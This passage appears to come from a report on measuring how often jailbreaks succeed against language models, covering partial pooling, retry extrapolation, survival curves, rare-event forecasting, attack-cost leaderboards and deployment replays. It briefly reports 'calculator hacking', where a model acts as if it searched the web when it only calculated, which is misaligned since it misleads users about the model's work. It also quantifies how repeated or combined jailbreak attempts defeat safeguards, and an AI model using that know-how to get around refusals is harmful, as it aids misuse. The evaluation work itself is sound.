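The model assumes that the effects at each level come from a common distribution, and it estimates how widely they spread. When it has little data on one seed, it can therefore use results from the others, which is called partial pooling. Suppose most seeds work about 20% of the time, and a new one succeeds on three of five tries. If the model gives the other seeds as much weight as five additional tries, it estimates the new seed's rate at (3 + 1) / (5 + 5), or 40%. With 300 successes in 500 tries, the estimate would be almost 60%, because the seed's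 own results would far outweigh the others. Partial pooling also reduces the overestimate from picking the seed with the best result.

The UK AI Security Institute has published software for such models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends these models particularly for small tests, with fewer than about 20 results per evaluation. It calls Miller's methods a useful start but criticises them for relying on large-sample approximations.

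In one example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average across all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them are about reasoning. The hierarchical model instead puts overall performance about midway between the two subjects. The researchers present this as a correction, but weighting the subjects equally is also a choice, and the company would still have to weight its results by real use.

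*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the report behind NIST's announcement, applies a similar method to 22 models. According to NIST, the method often gives narrower intervals than simple averages do, but requires more assumptions about the data. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Models averaged about 83% on two tasks, but results varied more between questions on the task that used simple tables, while models were less consistent when they repeated a question on the task about logical fallacies.

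For comparisons between Model A and Model B, Miller recommends giving both the same prompts and analyzing the difference in their results on each prompt. Some requests are hard for any jailbreak, and taking the difference cancels out this shared variation. If the two models' results have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with separate sets of prompts. The company should still group the differences by request or seed.

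Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule seems too generous, because a very small test of Model B would give an interval wide enough to contain almost any result for Model A. The company would do better to decide in advance how large a difference matters, then check whether the interval for the difference between the models excludes a difference that large.

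### Splitting the test budget

The variance at each level shows where additional tests would help most. If S is the number of seeds, V the number of variants per seed and K the number of tries per variant, then

variance of the rate = σ²(seeds) / S + σ²(variants) / (SV) + σ²(tries) / (SVK).

More seeds reduce all three terms, while more tries reduce only the last. The table shows several ways to divide about 1,000 tries when the overall rate is 30% and the three variances are 0.04, 0.05 and 0.12. It leaves out differences between base requests to keep the example short, and all its numbers are invented.

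| Seeds | Variants per seed | Tries per variant | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | ±39 points |
| 10 | 20 | 5 | ±13 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | ±13 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1 | ±6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | ±5 points |

With one seed, the company would calculate a margin of about ±3 points. It could not discover that its margin was actually ±39 points, because it would need several seeds to see how much they differ.

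If new prompts cost nothing, it is best to send each one once. But someone may have to write and check a prompt, and then repeats become worthwhile. For a set of independent prompts, the best number of tries per prompt is

K = √((cost of a prompt / cost of a try) × (variance between tries / variance between prompts)).

Suppose a prompt costs $4 to prepare and each try costs $0.50, including the judge. If the variance between tries is twice the variance between prompts, K is √(8 × 2), or 4. Using the same ratio of variances, Miller shows that for a fixed set of prompts, going from one try per prompt to two cuts the variance of the rate by a third, and going from one to four cuts it by half. No number of tries can cut it by more than two thirds.

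Lowering the temperature is not a good way to get by with fewer repeats. Miller shows that it can turn variation between tries into variation between prompts, which repeats cannot reduce.

The company won't know the variances before it starts, but it can estimate them with a small pilot of perhaps 20 seeds, a few variants of each and two tries per variant. It can then continue until its interval is narrow enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents a tool that uses hierarchical models to determine when to stop, based on the precision of the estimate. The stopping rule should not depend on whether the result is welcome. A team that stops as soon as the rate drops below the managers' limit will sometimes stop when the measured rate is low only by chance.

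### When nothing succeeds

If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in 1,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^1,000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.3% and smaller when p is higher, so the 95% upper limit on the rate after such a result is about 0.3%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n independent tests without a success is about 3/n (the "rule of three"), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

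Timm and colleagues' human labelers found no successful jailbreaks among 100 responses from Claude Opus 4.7. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the success rate, while a 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. The Wilson limit is higher because a two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three allows 5% at one end.

The rule is less reliable when prompts are clustered. If the 1,000 prompts are 25 paraphrases of each of 40 requests and the correlation is 0.2, the effective sample size of 172 gives a limit of about 1.7%. That figure is only a rough guide, because the limit depends on how success rates vary between requests. If they follow a beta distribution, a common choice for rates, the limit is about 0.9%. If Model A either always or never complies with a given request, the 1,000 prompts amount to only 40 tests and the limit is about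 7%. The company can't tell from the data which assumption is right, because a test without successes provides no information about how successes cluster. It has to take the correlation from earlier tests or report the limit under several assumptions.

The limit also applies only to the population that the prompts came from. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 among 1,000 random combinations of known techniques. Because software drew each combination separately, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.3% for such combinations. The result is much weaker evidence about new strategies, because the combinations used only 23 core strategies. Even if these were a random sample of all strategies, the upper limit on the share that would yield a universal jailbreak in a similar search would be about 12%.

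A judge that misses successes raises the limit further. If the company's judge detects 90% of successes and flags none of 1,000 independent responses, the limit is 0.3% / 0.9, or 0.33%. Misses matter more for the universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak had to succeed on at least 75% of requests to count. If the judge missed 23.6% of each jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to record 75%.

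When the judge's detection rate is unknown, people have to read some of the responses it did not flag. If they read 300 at random and find no missed successes, up to 1% of the unflagged responses could still be misses, by the rule of three. To support a limit of 0.3% without relying on the judge, they would have to read all 1,000 responses.

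## From one try to many tries and large deployments

The rates so far are for single tries. But a customer whom Model A refuses can send the request again, and a product with millions of users receives far more prompts than any test contains. To predict what happens in these cases, the company needs to know both the average chance of success and how it varies between requests.

### Why the average is not enough

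If a request succeeds with probability p on each of k independent tries, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^k. As with a judge's repeated false alarms, the chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Fictional framing works on 30% of tries on average. For ten tries, the formula gives 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. This is correct only if every request has the same 30% chance. The same average can arise in other ways:

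| Success probabilities (invented) | One try | Two tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every request | 30% | 51% | 97% |
| 10% for half the requests, 50% for the other half | 30% | 47% | 83% |
| 100% for three requests in ten, 0% for the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If tries are independent, 97% is the highest possible figure for this average. Any variation in difficulty between requests lowers the figure, because further successes on an easy request add nothing once the customer has the answer.

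Sending each request once gives a 30% success rate in all three cases, but sending each request twice shows the difference. Both tries succeed on 9% of requests in the first case, 13% in the second and 30% in the third. Sending each request once may be the most efficient way to estimate the average success rate, but a company that wants to know how much retrying helps an attacker has to send some requests more than once.

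The result also depends on what the customer wants. A customer who would accept any forbidden answer, and who picks a new request at random after each failure, has a 97% chance of getting one within ten tries in all three cases, but one who needs a particular answer may never get it.

The formula assumes that p is the same on every try. Its result is too low for an attacker who learns from each refusal, and too high if the product suspends the account after the third refusal.

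### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

The company could measure a success rate for each request, put each rate into the formula and average the results. This works badly for requests that never succeeded in the test, because their measured rate is zero and the formula then gives them no chance of succeeding in any number of tries. A request with a 0.5% chance per try has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row, yet it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 tries.

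Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, address this with a method called SABER. They assume that the requests' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1).

The beta distribution has mean α / (α + β), and a small α means that many requests have a chance of success close to zero on each try. SABER finds the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most probable. The fitted distribution allows a request with no successes in 100 tries to still have a small chance of succeeding.

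For a large number of tries N, the share of requests with at least one success is then approximately

1 − C × N^(−α),

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The version that worked best in most of the tests replaces C with the share of requests that had already succeeded after n tries:

share after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − share after n tries) × (n / N)^α.

If 60% of the company's requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.3, the remaining 40% shrinks by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2, with every tenfold increase in tries. The forecast for 1,000 tries is 80%, but it would be 68% if α were 0.1. Feng and colleagues write at one point that risk grows quickly when α is small, but their formula implies that it grows slowly.

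SABER was tested on 159 harmful requests in 12 combinations of three attack methods, two judges, and two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini). From 100 tries per request, it predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The largest error was about 6 points. SABER's forecast was too low in nine combinations and too high in two, so a developer should expect the real risk to be slightly higher than predicted.

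The number of tries can also change which attack looks stronger. On GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitalization succeeded less often on a single try than a model trained to write jailbreaks. By 15 tries per request, the random changes had succeeded on more requests than the trained model had.

Feng and colleagues also used the formula in reverse to predict how many tries an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of requests. Using data from 200 tries per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 tries for three combinations. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

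In these experiments, the attack method could write a new prompt for each try. The probabilities therefore apply to a base request under a given attack, and would not apply to pasting in the same prompt 1,000 times. They also include the judge's false alarms, which accumulate over many tries.

The beta distribution also implies that every request eventually succeeds. In the company's example, the forecast for a million tries is 97.5%, but if Model A never complies with a fifth of the requests, the true figure can't exceed 80%. A hundred tries per request can't distinguish a zero chance of success from a chance of one in 100,000. *Depth, Not Breadth* found that a single beta distribution did not fit its results, because some requests succeeded on nearly every try and many never did. It therefore added a separate group of requests with zero probability of success. SABER's tests support a tenfold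 extrapolation, but a forecast for a million tries would depend mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

### Counting the tries before the first success

Medical researchers have a method for studying how long something takes when some patients leave the study before it happens. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, applies it to jailbreaks, with the number of tries in place of time. A prompt "survives" as long as the model has not complied with it. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share that survives t tries is

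S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ),

where nᵢ is the number of prompts still in the test at try i, and dᵢ is the number that succeed on that try. The hazard is the chance that a prompt succeeds on try t if it has failed on all earlier ones:

h(t) = (S(t − 1) − S(t)) / S(t − 1).

Topol sent 60 harmful prompts to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, repeating each prompt word for word in a new conversation until the model complied or had received it ten times. Phi-3 Mini complied with 43% of the prompts within five tries and 52% within ten. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 8% and 10%, and Qwen 3 4B with 3% and 7%. In a statistical test, Phi-3 Mini differed clearly from the other two models, which did not differ significantly from each other.

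Phi-3 Mini's hazard was highest in the first few tries and then fell, probably because the easiest prompts succeeded first and left the test. Topol instead interprets the early peak as a window in which the safeguards weaken, and suggests that monitoring or resetting the conversation during this window might help. But every try already began in a new conversation, so earlier tries could not have affected the model.

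In the second row of the first table, half the requests have a 10% chance of success on every try and half have a 50% chance, so the hazard on the first try is 30%. By the second try, more of the easy requests than the hard ones have succeeded and dropped out, and the hazard is 24%. By the tenth it is 10%, because nearly all the remaining requests are hard ones. The hazard falls even though each request's own chance stays the same. Under SABER's beta distribution, the hazard on try t is α / (α + β + t − 1), which also falls with every try. A falling hazard in such a test is therefore evidence that requests differ, but it doesn't show whether the model becomes more or less resistant over repeated tries.

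The main advantage of survival analysis is that it can use incomplete sequences. If one customer gives up after two refusals and another after nine, both contribute to the estimate for as long as they kept trying. But the estimate is biased if customers with the weakest prompts give up first, because the remaining prompts are then better than average.

Judge errors are a particular problem here because a single false alarm ends a prompt's sequence of tries. In a separate check, Topol's judge disagreed with human labels on 17.1% of 749 cases and was inconclusive on another 6.4%. The differences between Phi-3 Mini and the other models are probably too large for judge errors to explain, but these errors make the exact curves uncertain.

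### Forecasting a larger deployment

In a large deployment, most tries come from different people with different prompts. If the company only wants to know how many successes to expect, the average success rate is enough. At 0.6 successes per 100,000 conversations, 10 million conversations would produce about 60, no matter how much the chance of success varies between prompts.

That average is hard to measure when a few rare prompts cause most of the harm. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has a 50% chance of success and the rest have none. A test with 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no dangerous prompt. A deployment with a million prompts would contain about 100, and they would produce about 50 harmful answers.

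ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* states the general problem as estimating how often a model's output has some property, over a defined distribution of inputs, when the probability is too small to detect by ordinary sampling. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) approach this by measuring each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the behavior. A query that doesn't produce the behavior on its only try could have an elicitation probability of one in a billion or one in five, and a simple count of failures would be the same in either case.

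They then study how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. They convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the upper tail of these scores often has a simple form. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

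In an invented example, the top one in 100 of the company's queries has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the top one in 1,000 has at least 1%. These correspond to −ln p values of 6.9 and 4.6, so −ln p falls by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this trend continues, −ln p falls to 3.1 for the top one in 10,000 and 2.0 for the top one in 100,000, or probabilities of about 5% and 13%. The company would then expect a deployment with 100,000 queries to include a query that works about 13% of the time, even though its test might produce no successes.

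The same line yields three forecasts:

| Forecast | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among n queries |
| Behavior frequency | The share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one harmful output if each of n queries runs once |

Aggregate risk can be high even when the worst-query risk is low. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the probability of at least one harmful output is 63%.

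Most of the tests used Claude models from 2024 and queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of just the highest. They were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so some of the rest must have been very far off. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the other method.

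To save computing time, these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence for each substance, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 complete answers to each query and checked them for a keyword that suggested harmful information. This is a crude check, but the forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would have more than a 50% chance of producing an answer with the keyword.

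All these results assume that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not test what happens when it fails. In their experiments, the same generator produced both sets, and the simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests. The company's generated variants don't come from the same distribution as its deployment queries. A random sample of past attempts would match that distribution more closely, until customers changed their methods.

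The method also works only if the tail is smooth. In the example with one dangerous prompt in 10,000, the other prompts have no chance of success, so the dangerous one couldn't be predicted from their scores. Similarly, if a new jailbreak works 70% of the time but nothing in the test resembles it, a line through the test's highest scores can't predict it. The forecast covers only larger numbers of the kinds of prompt already in the test.

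### Measuring very small chances

Forecasts from a tail need accurate probabilities for individual prompts, and measuring these can take many tries. A prompt that succeeds once in 10,000 tries on average has a 95% chance of never succeeding in 500 ordinary tries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how common such small probabilities are in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak to five open models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

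To avoid running 10,000 tries per request, the researchers make a copy of the model that complies more often. They do this by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, a technique called activation steering. They sample answers from the unsafe copy and correct for the change with the importance weighting that the company used for its kinds of prompt:

estimated chance = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x).

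The sum runs over k sampled answers. For each answer x, h(x) is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the chance that the original model would write exactly that answer, and q(x) is the chance that the copy would. Suppose the copy writes 10 harmful answers in 100 tries, and each is 10,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original. The estimate is then 10 × 0.0001 / 100, or one in 100,000.

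This method matched the results of 10,000 ordinary tries with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The copy must be unsafe enough to produce harmful answers but similar enough to the original that the weights given to its samples don't vary too much, so the researchers tune the strength of the steering and blend the copy with the original. They also report some chances as low as five in a trillion, which 10,000 ordinary tries can't confirm. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so the company could use it on Model A, but an outside tester usually could not.

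### What similar paraphrases can predict

Angell and colleagues then used their method to measure how much wording matters. They had the language model Grok 3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get past the refusal. In one case, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million for the original request to 19% for the version most likely to produce one. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording, but they found shifts of several orders of magnitude across the data.

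The 309 requests and 25 versions gave 7,725 prompts. The researchers put a random 30% into an evaluation set and treated the rest as a deployment. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose chance of a harmful answer is at most τ, the probability that the worst of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

They estimated F from the evaluation set and found that the formula predicted the worst risk among the remaining prompts reliably.

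The result is weaker than it sounds, because the split put paraphrases of the same request in both the evaluation set and the deployment. On average, 7 or 8 of a request's 25 versions went into the evaluation set and the rest into the deployment. The chance that a given request had no version in the evaluation set was 0.7^25, or about one in 7,500. Nearly all the deployment prompts were therefore new wordings of requests that the evaluation had already covered.

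Suppose only three of the 309 requests are dangerous, and most paraphrases of those three work half the time. A random split of the paraphrases puts about 22 of theirs into the evaluation set, so the forecast will include the danger. If the researchers instead kept all the paraphrases of a request together, there would be about a 34% chance that all three dangerous requests ended up in the deployment set. The model would then look much safer in the evaluation than it is.

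The experiment therefore supports a forecast about customers who reword familiar requests, but it provides little evidence about new requests or new jailbreaks. It also hardly tests extrapolation to a larger scale, because the deployment set was only a little over twice as large as the evaluation set. For a stricter test, the company could hold back whole requests, whole seeds and a second generator, as it did when it checked the retraining. It could also make the held-back set 100 times as large as the evaluation set.

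### A lower bound from the prompts a search finds

A search for jailbreaks can't give a failure rate, but it can give a minimum for that rate if the company knows how common the successful prompts are. Transluce, the non-profit lab behind the investigator models that write prompts to provoke a chosen response, has developed a measure based on this idea, called the propensity bound (PRBO). Neil Chowdhury (2025), a researcher at the lab, describes it as a variational lower bound on the probability that a model shows a given behavior. According to the lab's entry in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the bound covers both how often and how strongly responses meet a written criterion, and the lab trains agents to write realistic prompts that elicit the behavior.

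For a simple yes-or-no behavior, a bound of this type has the form

ln P ≥ Σ q(x) × [ln s(x) + ln(d(x)/q(x))].

P is the behavior's overall probability in some reference population of prompts. For each prompt x, d(x) is the frequency of x in that population, q(x) is how often the agent writes x, and s(x) is the chance that x produces the behavior. The inequality holds because the average of the logarithms of a set of numbers is never higher than the logarithm of the numbers' average.

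Suppose the agent writes a group of fictional framings that make up one in 10,000 prompts in the reference population. It writes them in their natural proportions, and each works half the time. The lower bound is then 0.5 × 1/10,000, so the behavior occurs in at least one in 20,000 prompts. The true rate may be higher because other prompts may also work.

A single seed gives a lower bound on the failure rate in the same way. If the tester's prompt works 70% of the time and one conversation in a billion contains exactly that text, the failure rate is at least 0.7 in a billion. This bound is correct but too low to be useful, so the agent has to look for prompts that are common as well as effective.

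The bound depends on the reference population, which may not resemble customers' prompts if a language model supplies the frequencies. A high bound shows that the behavior is common in the reference population, even if the search missed most of the ways to cause it. A low bound is less informative, because a better search might raise it.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

Determined attackers' attempts have no stable frequencies, so a developer can instead estimate how much effort a jailbreak takes them. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. The share of systems broken would not have shown this improvement, because every system tested was still broken eventually.

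FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 expresses the effort in dollars. Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who combines known techniques at random. The attacker first tries each combination on eight harmful requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The survivors go through a longer test, for a total of 103 requests, and the attacker stops at the first combination that works on at least 75% of them. The cost is roughly

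price per try × combinations tested × tries per combination.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a try costs $0.10, one combination in ten passes the first test, and one in 50 is a universal jailbreak. The first test takes 8 tries, and combinations that pass get 95 more, so the attacker needs 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 tries per combination on average. Finding a universal jailbreak takes about 50 combinations, which cost 50 × 17.5 × $0.10 = $87.50. Without the first test, every combination would get all 103 tries, and the cost would be 50 × 103 × $0.10 = $515.

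Timm and colleagues also raise the estimated cost when the successful jailbreaks share most of their techniques, because jailbreaks clustered in a small part of the search space are harder to find at random. The correction uses Kish's effective sample size, extended to account for overlap.

FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking a model at $58 for Grok 4.5, less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These amounts depend heavily on the assumed attacker. For cyberattack requests on Grok 4.5, the launch statement gives $24, while the technical report gives $206 for an attacker who uses the two-stage test and $954 for one who skips the first stage. The $24 figure seems to be the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The order of the models is more reliable than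 the amounts, because Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, under every setting the researchers tried.

The tests found no universal jailbreak in those two models, so the figure of more than $14,000 comes from the rule of three. It is the same for both models and for biological requests on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the tests also found none. It therefore reflects the size of the test and can't show which of these safeguards is stronger. Timm and colleagues write that if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least this much. This claim is too strong, because the rule of three gives a lower bound on the average cost. An attacker whose average cost is $14,000 has about a 63% chance of finding a jailbreak before spending that much.

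The estimate also applies only to attackers who search in this way, not to experts who choose techniques by hand or attackers who adapt their prompts to the model's answers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that the amounts reflect FAR.AI's own tools and are not market prices. The amounts also cover only the first discovery. Once someone posts a universal jailbreak on a forum, anyone who sees it can use it for the price of a single message until the developer blocks it.

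### Choosing a measure for the decision

The company can now choose among several measures, depending on what it has to decide:

| Measure | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|
| Average rate multiplied by the number of attempts | Whether the expected harm from fraud answers justifies a delay |
| Share of requests that succeed within k tries | How many refusals to allow before suspending an account |
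| Forecast of the worst query, or of at least one success | Whether to release a model when a single harmful answer would be too many |
| Lower bound from a search | Whether a behavior is already too common to accept |
| Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Whether safeguards need more investment, and which model resists a given kind of attacker better |

For consumer fraud, the first two are the most useful, because each answer does limited harm and the company can estimate how often people try. Suppose, as in the second row of the first table, that each try has a 10% chance of success for half the requests and a 50% chance for the other half. A customer who tries each request ten times gets an answer to 83% of them. If the company suspends accounts after three refusals, the figure falls to 57%, provided the customer doesn't open another account. The average success rate per try is 30%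 under both policies, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

The expected number of successes is less useful when the request is for help with a biological weapon, because very few people try and one success could be catastrophic. The cost of an attack relative to the attacker's budget is more relevant. A safeguard that costs $300 to break may stop someone who is merely curious, but won't stop a group with a budget. We would learn little about either kind of attacker from customers' average success rate, since most customers never search for a universal jailbreak.

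## Comparing test rates with rates in deployment

Once Model A is on sale, the company can check its forecasts against the deployment rate, the rate in customers' real conversations. OpenAI did this for several of its models and published the results in June 2026. It made its forecasts with an unusual test, in which a new model answers messages that people had already sent to an older one.

### Replaying old conversations on a new model

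Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this method deployment simulation. They picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations that software had stripped of identifying details. For each message, they deleted everything after it and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content, help with crimes and made-up tool results. The share of bad replies was the forecast. After the release, the same graders scored replies that users had received from the new model, and the researchers compared the two rates.

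The new model receives messages in the same proportions as people sent them to the old one, so the forecast needs no weights. But it depends on whose conversations the researchers could use. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, dated August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4, and the researchers needed them to check the forecasts for that model. They left out temporary chats, enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who plan to misuse a model may prefer temporary chats, so the sample could underrepresent them.

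The researchers compared the replays with a test that OpenAI already reports in its system cards. Its prompts also come from real users, but OpenAI chose them because earlier models had answered them badly. The paper's figures for GPT-5.4 show how far such a test can be from deployment:

| Kind of content | Bad answers to the chosen prompts | Bad answers in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
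| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 0.011% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% |

The test rate is about 1,200 times the deployment rate for violence and about 60 times for sexual content. The test rate for the last two kinds is zero, although both occurred in deployment. OpenAI doesn't present these test results as deployment rates, and dividing them all by the same number wouldn't give deployment rates.

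### How accurate the forecasts were

Before a release, a developer wants to know whether each kind of misbehavior will become more or less common. Across three releases and nine kinds of forbidden content, the deployment rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the chosen prompts did so in 7. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for example, bad answers about violent crime fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in deployment. The replays had predicted a fall, but the rate on the chosen prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

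The contrast is a little weaker than it looks, because three of the chosen prompts' six misses concern extremism, where every model scored 0% and the test therefore predicted no change. In the other ten cases, the replays were right nine times and the chosen prompts seven. When the deployment rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the two methods made 8 and 9 correct predictions out of 14, which is not much better than guessing.

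The replays also forecast the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Over 60 comparisons, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates. But a high correlation is easy to get because some kinds of misbehavior are more than 100 times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.88 for the replays and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

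The researchers' main statistical test found no overall gain over the simple forecast of no change either (p = 0.66). The replays did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 of the 20 kinds, and the replays came closer on 8 of those. But this second comparison favors the replays, because a forecast of no change has to be wrong when a rate changes that much, and a developer doesn't know before the release which rates will change. The replays are therefore more useful as a warning of large changes than as a replacement for the old rates.

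The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before they first looked at the results. Later they found mistakes in the figures for both simpler methods, and correcting these made the replays look less impressive. They published all three versions of the analysis. The company should also settle its forecast, its judge and the comparison dates in advance, as it did with the family's definition.

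The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Repeating GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations on GPT-5.4. Since the users' messages and the model were the same, any gap between the replayed and actual rates had to come from chance or the test setup. The setup explained most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem, which they have since fixed, was that their replays ran the model through different software from the one that serves customers.

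According to OpenAI, the experiments could not measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

The comparison also can't reveal mistakes that the graders make in both the replays and the real conversations. If a grader wrongly flagged 10 of every 100,000 replies, both rates would rise by 10 per 100,000. A forecast of 1 would then appear as 11, and a true deployment rate of 5 would appear as 15.

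### What carries over to jailbreaks

Williams and colleagues measured misbehavior in ordinary use and did not separate jailbreaks from other messages. If someone used a fictional scene to get fraud instructions from GPT-5.4, the reply would presumably count as help with non-violent crime, as would a reply to someone who simply asked. The study therefore gives no success rate for fictional framing or any other jailbreak family, and a forecast for a single family could be much less accurate.

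The company can still use the procedure, but random replays would contain very few jailbreaks. In the earlier invented example, 2 of every 100,000 conversations contain a fictional-framing attempt, and 30% of attempts succeed. A replay of 200,000 conversations would include about four attempts, with about a 30% chance that none succeeded. The company would do better to search 10 million old conversations and replay the 200 or so attempts in them. For rare failures, the paper similarly suggests oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterward. However, the company's filter would have to find the attempts, and it misses some kinds more often than others.

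The company can also locate errors the way the researchers did. Suppose 30% of 200 logged attempts on Model A succeeded, but only 15% succeed when the company replays them on the same model. The gap is too large to be chance, so something in the test setup must be wrong, such as a missing system prompt.

A replay is less reliable for predicting what attackers will do next, because it stops after one reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the researchers' estimates. That is plausible for ordinary misbehavior, but many jailbreak conversations end as soon as the attacker succeeds. Suppose a customer sent the novel scene to an older model, got the instructions and left. If the new model refuses the scene, the replay records a failed attempt, but a real customer might then try a screenplay. Replays can therefore make a stricter model look safer than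 it will be in deployment.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low for 8 of the 11 kinds of forbidden content. This is only weak evidence that users adapted, because the test setup was also a major source of error.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside testers can't see a company's private conversations with users. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried to use WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations that researchers have also searched for jailbreaks. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations on five OpenAI models to forecast the rates of 19 kinds of misbehavior, then compared the forecasts with the rates in deployment. The forecasts were off by roughly a factor of three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11.

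The main paper gives a somewhat smaller average error, a factor of 2.44 for WildChat compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan and Carroll note that their figures may differ because they included additional models. Either way, WildChat does surprisingly well, given that its conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and were with much older models. It would be less help in choosing between Model A and Model B. Williams and colleagues report that WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance.

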